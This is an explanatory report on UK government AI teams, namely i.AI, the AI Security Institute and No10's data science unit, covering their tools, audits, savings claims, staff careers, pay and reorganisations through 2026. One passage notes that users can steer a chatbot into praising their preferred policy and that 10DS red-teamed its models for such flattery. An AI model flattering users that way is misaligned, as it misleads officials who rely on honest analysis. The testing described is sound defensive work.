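Redbox was a chat assistant that summarised documents and drafted briefings for civil servants. A civil servant suggested it at a hackathon run by 10DS. In a survey cited by Vallance (2025) in *Electronic Government*, 269 users reported that it saved them a median of two hours a week on the task they used it for most. At its peak, Redbox had 5,330 users.

i.AI then stopped developing it because Microsoft and other companies had begun to include similar assistants in software that departments already bought. This was a sensible decision, and one that government technology projects often put off for too long. i.AI released the code, and the engineers passed on what they had learned to the team building a chatbot for GOV.UK. The episode does show how exposed a small public team is when it builds a general-purpose product that large companies also want to sell.

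Minute transcribes and summarises meetings. By January 2026, 1,000 officials in 22 local councils were using it, and the housing ministry was turning it into a service for every council, according to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Extract converts old planning documents into data that planning software can use, and DSIT expected to offer it to all councils by spring 2026. Extract addresses a narrower problem than Redbox's, and commercial software suppliers have less reason to solve it unprompted.

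### Ten pilots and a rule about funding

Dowden said in his speech that i.AI had already started ten pilots. He described three: a tool for spotting fraud and error in pharmacies, another for moving asylum seekers out of hotels more efficiently, and Consult. Asked for all ten in a parliamentary question in May 2024, Burghart (2024), in *Government Departments*, named Consult, Redbox and Caddy, an assistant for advisers and call handlers that i.AI had built with the charity Citizens Advice. He also mentioned an agreement to work with NHS England, which isn't a pilot. The speech and the answer together identify five tools. Burghart said that i.AI would give details of the others as they passed its tests. Waiting until then is reasonable for an incubator, but it meant that nobody outside government could check the figure of ten.

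Dowden's more ambitious promise, agreed with the Treasury, was that departments would get funding for AI projects only if they collaborated with i.AI. This could have given a small team real power over much larger departments, and it would have prevented some duplication.

It would also have been a lot of work. In the National Audit Office's survey, 61 government bodies were piloting or planning AI, typically with four projects each. That suggests roughly 240 projects, for a team of 30 that also had its own tools to build.

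There is little sign that the rule gave the centre much control. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises public spending, was "seriously concerned whether DSIT has sufficient leverage" over the rest of the public sector. By then i.AI was part of DSIT. Asked how DSIT would influence other departments, officials stressed political leadership and prioritisation, and also mentioned stronger spending controls for high-risk AI. The Department for Transport did not wait for i.AI's tools. It worked with the Alan Turing Institute to develop its own AI tool for analysing the roughly 55 consultations it runs each year.

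### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023, just as i.AI was starting, and 87 replied. Of these, 37% were already using AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. The auditors found that i.AI, DSIT and the Cabinet Office's digital strategy unit all had a role in AI adoption, with no department clearly in charge. They also found no systematic way for bodies to share what they had learned.

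Skills were a barrier for 70% of the bodies, and poor access to good data for 62%. i.AI was partly a response to the skills shortage, and its salaries helped. The Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that government paid its technical architects about £30,000 a year less than private companies, and that around half of the digital and data jobs it advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. A department with these vacancies may want i.AI's software but have nobody to connect it to its systems or maintain it.

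Old technology is a harder problem for a team of 60. DSIT estimated that 28% of central government's systems were out of date in 2024, and 21 of the 72 most dangerous had no funding for repairs. The Public Accounts Committee acknowledged i.AI's tools but found few examples in government of AI working at scale. Sarah Munby, DSIT's top official, did not really dispute this. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), she said that building more AI would not change the system without the right talent, procurement and funding.

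### Billions in savings

Ministers have attributed much larger sums to AI than i.AI has measured. Dowden cited a think tank's estimate of £24 billion a year, and the Labour government later adopted a figure of £45 billion for digital technology and AI together. The Tony Blair Institute estimated £40 billion for AI alone. Shearer and Davies recall in *Code Dependency* (2026) that critics ridiculed the institute for asking ChatGPT which public sector tasks AI could do and then counting all the time saved as money.

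Using ChatGPT to sort the tasks is a smaller problem than turning the saved time into money. Models have improved so much since the sorting was done that the estimated share of tasks they can do is now more likely to be too low than too high. But when Minute saved officials an hour on writing up a meeting, they spent it on more important work. The public may well benefit, but the department's wage bill stays the same.

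In May 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd (2026) replied for the government in *Public Sector* that the £45 billion was "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving". She also cited the digital strategy unit's estimate that AI could cut baseline spending by 31%. The National Audit Office had warned in 2024 that a similar estimate by the unit, that AI could automate almost a third of civil service tasks, took no account of feasibility or cost.

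Lloyd's description is fair, though other ministers have been less careful. The announcement of Consult's first live use said that technology "offers" £45 billion in savings. Even if Consult eliminated the whole £20 million cost of analysing consultations, the government would need 2,250 tools of equal value to reach that total. *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office called in July 2026 for better workforce planning to secure the savings.

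## What the teams shared, where they sat in government and how commentators saw them

AISI and i.AI did different work, and until July 2024 they belonged to different departments. Most of what they had in common came from 10DS. Laura Gilbert ran 10DS and i.AI at the same time, remaining director of 10DS for eleven months after Dowden named her as i.AI's leader in February 2024.

AISI had its own director, but 10DS helped it get started. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that it was working with 10DS to get its researchers the computing power to fine-tune models (train them further) and study how they work inside. Hogarth wanted these researchers to have the same resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. 10DS's budget was only about £2 million a year, so it can't have bought much computing power itself and more likely helped the Taskforce choose and set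 up its systems.

### The No10 fellows

The No10 Innovation Fellowship supplied people to both teams. Its *Meet Our Fellows* lists 14 fellows, who worked for organisations including AISI, i.AI and the Foreign Office.

Eoin Mulgrew, who runs the fellowship, told a conference for AI engineers that early fellows helped to establish AISI's work on cybersecurity and that one of them, Harry Coppock, led work on Inspect, AISI's evaluation software (Mulgrew, 2026, *Rewiring the State*). He also called i.AI a spin-out of the fellowship and said that fellows made up much of its original technical team.

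Mulgrew was there partly to recruit, so he had a reason to make the fellowship sound productive. Fourteen fellows spread over several organisations could have filled only a small part of the 30-strong team i.AI had by February 2024, so his claim is plausible only for its first few engineers. But he did use the word "spin-out" with some care, and wouldn't apply it to Justice AI, a Ministry of Justice team, even though its founder had been a fellow.

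Moves between i.AI and AISI are much harder to document. Of the three fellows Mulgrew discussed individually, Coppock went to AISI and the other two worked on prisons and the justice system. The known fellows went from No10 to one team or the other, though some engineers may have switched between the two without anyone publicising it.

The two teams could have shared knowledge without sharing staff. i.AI built Consult on an OpenAI model and Extract on Google's Gemini, while AISI was studying weaknesses in the leading companies' models. There is little public evidence that i.AI's engineers benefited from what AISI learned.

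Some methods appeared in more than one team. By 2026, 10DS was building a tool that let officials simulate changes to Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. A user who already likes a policy can steer a chatbot into praising it, so 10DS red-teamed its models for flattery before releasing them. It was also evaluating frontier models as school tutors, and about 70 teachers played their own pupils in the first tests. This work resembles AISI's testing, applied to the kind of product i.AI makes. But AI companies also routinely use red-teaming, so 10DS may not have learned it from AISI.

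### Four careers

Senior officials and advisers moved between these posts more visibly than engineers did. Ollie Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team and the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office before he became director of the Taskforce in 2023. He stayed on as AISI's founding director. In August 2025 he became interim director general for AI at DSIT, responsible for both AISI and "AI opportunities", according to his official profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, former AI chief at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him at AISI, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. A year later Civil Service World identified Ilott as head of the 2026 AI Taskforce.

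Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in the same month as Ilott's promotion. She kept that post while splitting her time between AISI and No10, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). Her work went well beyond safety. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants data centres, and with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine. At the end of September 2026 she gave up both full-time posts to become AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the 2026 AI Taskforce.

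Matt Clifford, a start-up investor, was vice-chair of the 2023 Taskforce's advisory board and one of Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley summit. He then wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the Labour government. The plan, which DSIT published in January 2025, covered the whole economy, including the use of AI in public services.

Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI until July 2024 and led the work to set up AISI. He had also sat on the board of the Cabinet Office, where i.AI was first based, since 2020 and spent three years on an advisory board for GDS, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. In November 2026 he was one of the two AISI directors who wrote to Burnham.

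These careers gave AI policy some continuity through two changes of prime minister. People from AISI also came to run much more than safety testing, as Ilott and Leung both moved from the institute into posts that covered growth and public services. But the government relied on so few people that when Leung stepped back, the Prime Minister lost his AI adviser and AISI lost its full-time technology chief in the same week.

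### A laboratory and a product team

Both teams used the language of start-ups. Hogarth called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government" and said it was hiring "at start-up speed". The "incubator" in i.AI's name is a business term for an organisation that helps new companies get started, and Dowden described i.AI's pilots as projects to prove and then "scale up". Mulgrew went further, calling the fellowship a "small insurgent unit", according to the transcript published by the conference's organiser, AI Engineer.

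Hogarth also praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy, and this comparison to the army engineer who ran the atomic bomb project suits AISI better than his other one. The team was always going to keep some of its findings secret, because the Taskforce's first advisory board included not only the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the safety researcher Paul Christiano but also the director of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security.

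Secrecy has also affected what AISI's own experts can do. Peter Wallich, formerly its senior adviser on AI risk, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that security clearance is slow and restrictive. Experts who haven't lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified meetings, which is a serious problem for an institute that recruits internationally.

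i.AI had less to hide and more reason to publish. Another department can adapt a released tool, and a published evaluation may persuade officials to try it. The distinction isn't complete, because AISI also gives away Inspect. But it gives away the equipment for testing and keeps many of the results, while i.AI publishes its test results as well as code.

A failure at AISI could also do more harm than one at i.AI. i.AI could drop Redbox once commercial products had caught up, and lose little beyond the cost of building it. If AISI missed a dangerous ability in a new model, ministers might not find out until someone had used it. The start-up habit of trying things quickly and abandoning most of them therefore suits i.AI's products better than AISI's conclusions.

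AISI depended on companies to provide their models, and i.AI depended on public bodies to provide usable data. In *How to build an AI team in government*, Wani (2026) summarised a draft guide to i.AI's experience that he helped write for the International Growth Centre, a research organisation. He named poor data infrastructure as potentially the largest single barrier to wider use. NHS data sits in many separate systems, and most older council records have never been turned into digital data.

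### Pay and recruitment in 2026

Wani cited an i.AI advertisement offering AI engineers £105,000 to £115,000. He estimated that each would cost the government £163,000 to £178,000 a year, including pension contributions and overheads. A consultant from one of the four largest accounting firms, at £900 to £1,400 a day, would cost £198,000 to £308,000 for 220 days.

That comparison assumes the government needs somebody all year. On Wani's figures, the engineer becomes cheaper than the consultant after about 115 to 200 days of work, depending on the rates. For shorter jobs, a department would save money by hiring the consultant. His stronger argument is that an employee carries what they have learned to the next project.

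Mulgrew gave an example of this from 10DS. The Cabinet Office was preparing to pay outside lawyers £1.5 million to analyse Britain's entire statute book, and new laws would have made the analysis out of date before the lawyers finished. Instead, one engineer spent a couple of weeks with the department's own lawyers and built a tool that they could rerun whenever the law changed. A fortnight of an engineer's time at i.AI's rates costs less than £10,000. The saving depends on how much checking the lawyers have to do and on whether the department would otherwise have spent the £1.5 million.

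Recruitment methods for the same year are easier to compare than salaries. The fellowship took people only from outside government, paid market rates "within reason" and replaced the usual civil service selection process with a technical one. It accepted about one applicant in 130. AISI kept more of the ordinary system but had special permission to hire faster. Wallich described a pilot of "Class Approvals", which kept the normal standards for interviews and oversight. The name suggests that managers could get approval for a category of posts at once.

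Wallich thought that some well-meant civil service hiring rules still hindered AISI. Removing names from applications and giving every candidate the same panel interview can make it harder to recognise a specialist whose value lies in a small body of unusual research. He has a point about specialists, but the rules exist partly to stop managers from hiring their friends, and a field this small, where many candidates know each other, needs some of that protection.

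Clifford's plan recommended a separate career path for senior technical staff, technical screening of applicants, and pay of at least 75% of the private-sector rate for AI jobs. According to a slide in Mulgrew's talk, digital specialists in government earn 35% less than those in the private sector. If AI jobs have the same gap, the government would have to raise pay by about 15% to reach Clifford's minimum. Wallich's complaint about rigid promotion suggests that a higher starting salary would not be enough to keep people.

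### Where the teams sat

i.AI began in the Cabinet Office, in a part of it called the Prime Minister's Delivery Group, as *Incubator for Automation and Innovation* records. It has since changed home more often than either of the other teams.

| Date | 10DS | AISI | i.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | No10 | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| July 2024 | No10 | DSIT | DSIT (move announced) |
| January 2025 | No10 | DSIT | GDS, within DSIT |
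| July 2026 | No10 | Cabinet Office | GDS, within the culture department |

Labour ordered the 2024 transfer soon after it took office. BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* lists GDS, the digital strategy unit and i.AI among the teams that went to DSIT. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister was still telling MPs in November that i.AI "will move" and that data science in the Prime Minister's Office would stay as it was. i.AI left the department most closely tied to No10, while 10DS, where i.AI's first leader and some of its first engineers had come from, stayed behind.

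In January 2025 the government merged i.AI, the digital strategy unit and the Geospatial Commission, which dealt with location data, into a larger GDS (GOV.UK, *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence*).

AISI and i.AI then shared a department until July 2026, but this doesn't seem to have brought them much closer. The best-documented sharing, including the computing help and the first fellows, dates from 2023 and early 2024, when they were in separate departments but both had strong links to No10.

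### The 2026 AI Taskforce

Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, within days of becoming prime minister. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. GDS went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and most of DSIT's work on science and innovation went to an enlarged business department.

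The fact sheet did not mention i.AI. The clearest statement of where it sits is in the Institute for Government's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, in which Dunlop wrote that GDS "now includes i.AI". As part of GDS, i.AI most probably belongs to the culture department in December 2026. Some doubt remains because its job is to get the public sector using AI, and responsibility for that went to the Cabinet Office. Its GOV.UK page does not resolve this, as it still lists DSIT as the parent department.

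The 2026 AI Taskforce took over directing the government's AI strategy, including growth and public services. It sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also houses No10 and is responsible for AISI. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends Cabinet.

The government announced all this in a press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, which described AI as being at the centre of government "for the first time". That claim is doubtful, because the 2023 Taskforce also reported to the Prime Minister, i.AI started in the Cabinet Office, and 10DS had been building AI tools inside No10. Ministers in both years also promised to copy the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce.

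One office is now responsible for both AI safety and adoption, much as Blair and Hague had wanted. It also contains 10DS, as part of No10, but probably not i.AI. The people in charge of AI adoption therefore now appear to work for a different minister from the government's best-known team of AI builders.

Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake. She argued that the department could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy, and that it had just recovered from its last reorganisation. She said such changes could cost hundreds of millions of pounds. *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026), a comment article in Civil Service World, made a similar objection to separating AI policy from digital and data policy.

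The government does have a case for moving adoption to the centre. The Public Accounts Committee had doubted whether DSIT had enough power over other departments, and a taskforce with a direct line to the Prime Minister should have more. Dunlop answered that GDS had also struggled to change departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. On balance she seems right about i.AI, because the Taskforce can tell departments to adopt AI but will need engineers to help them, and it would have been simpler to put both in the same place.

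### Who treated them as a pair

Politicians have paired safety with adoption more often than they have paired AISI with i.AI. In February 2024 Dowden said Britain was leading the world in AI safety and that Sunak had asked him to make the country lead in public-sector adoption too. He then talked about i.AI at length without mentioning AISI. Kyle made much the same comparison in his foreword to Clifford's plan in January 2025, though he was talking about AI's opportunities in general.

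Clifford cited AISI as evidence that government could hire top researchers. He recommended an internal headhunting team to build on that success, and he wanted AISI to keep growing. For public services, he recommended a "rapid prototyping capability" with in-house AI experts. That describes i.AI's work quite well, but he did not mention i.AI in the recommendation.

Wani, who had worked on the guide to i.AI, connected the two teams directly. His last lesson from i.AI was that governments can build the state capacity to do hard things and that the rewards are high, "as the UK's AI Security Institute also shows". He did not develop the comparison. Dunlop mentioned i.AI once and did not discuss AISI, while Wallich drew his lessons about recruitment from AISI alone. These comments are too few to show a consensus about the two teams.

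Joe Hill (2026) of the think tank Re:State argued in *Why we need a Scaling State* that central teams tend to produce pilots that never spread, and that giving every official a chatbot may help individuals without changing how a department works. He instead wanted centrally funded technical teams to work inside departments and choose their own projects, and said the No10 fellowship was already showing that this worked on a small scale. Accenture, a consultancy that sells this sort of help to governments, supported the paper behind the article.

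Hill also noticed that the memoranda the government had signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised cooperation on AI in the public sector but gave departments no way to buy the companies' products. None of the three was on the main lists of approved suppliers that Hill checked, and officials were often unsure whether they could buy the models through an existing cloud contract.

Mulgrew was more cautious than Hill about spreading the fellowship's approach. Some fellows stay in government and start their own teams, but he thought this was far too slow for the size of the problem. Ministers had let a small group work under different rules to show what it could do, and he wanted those rules to become normal for everyone else.
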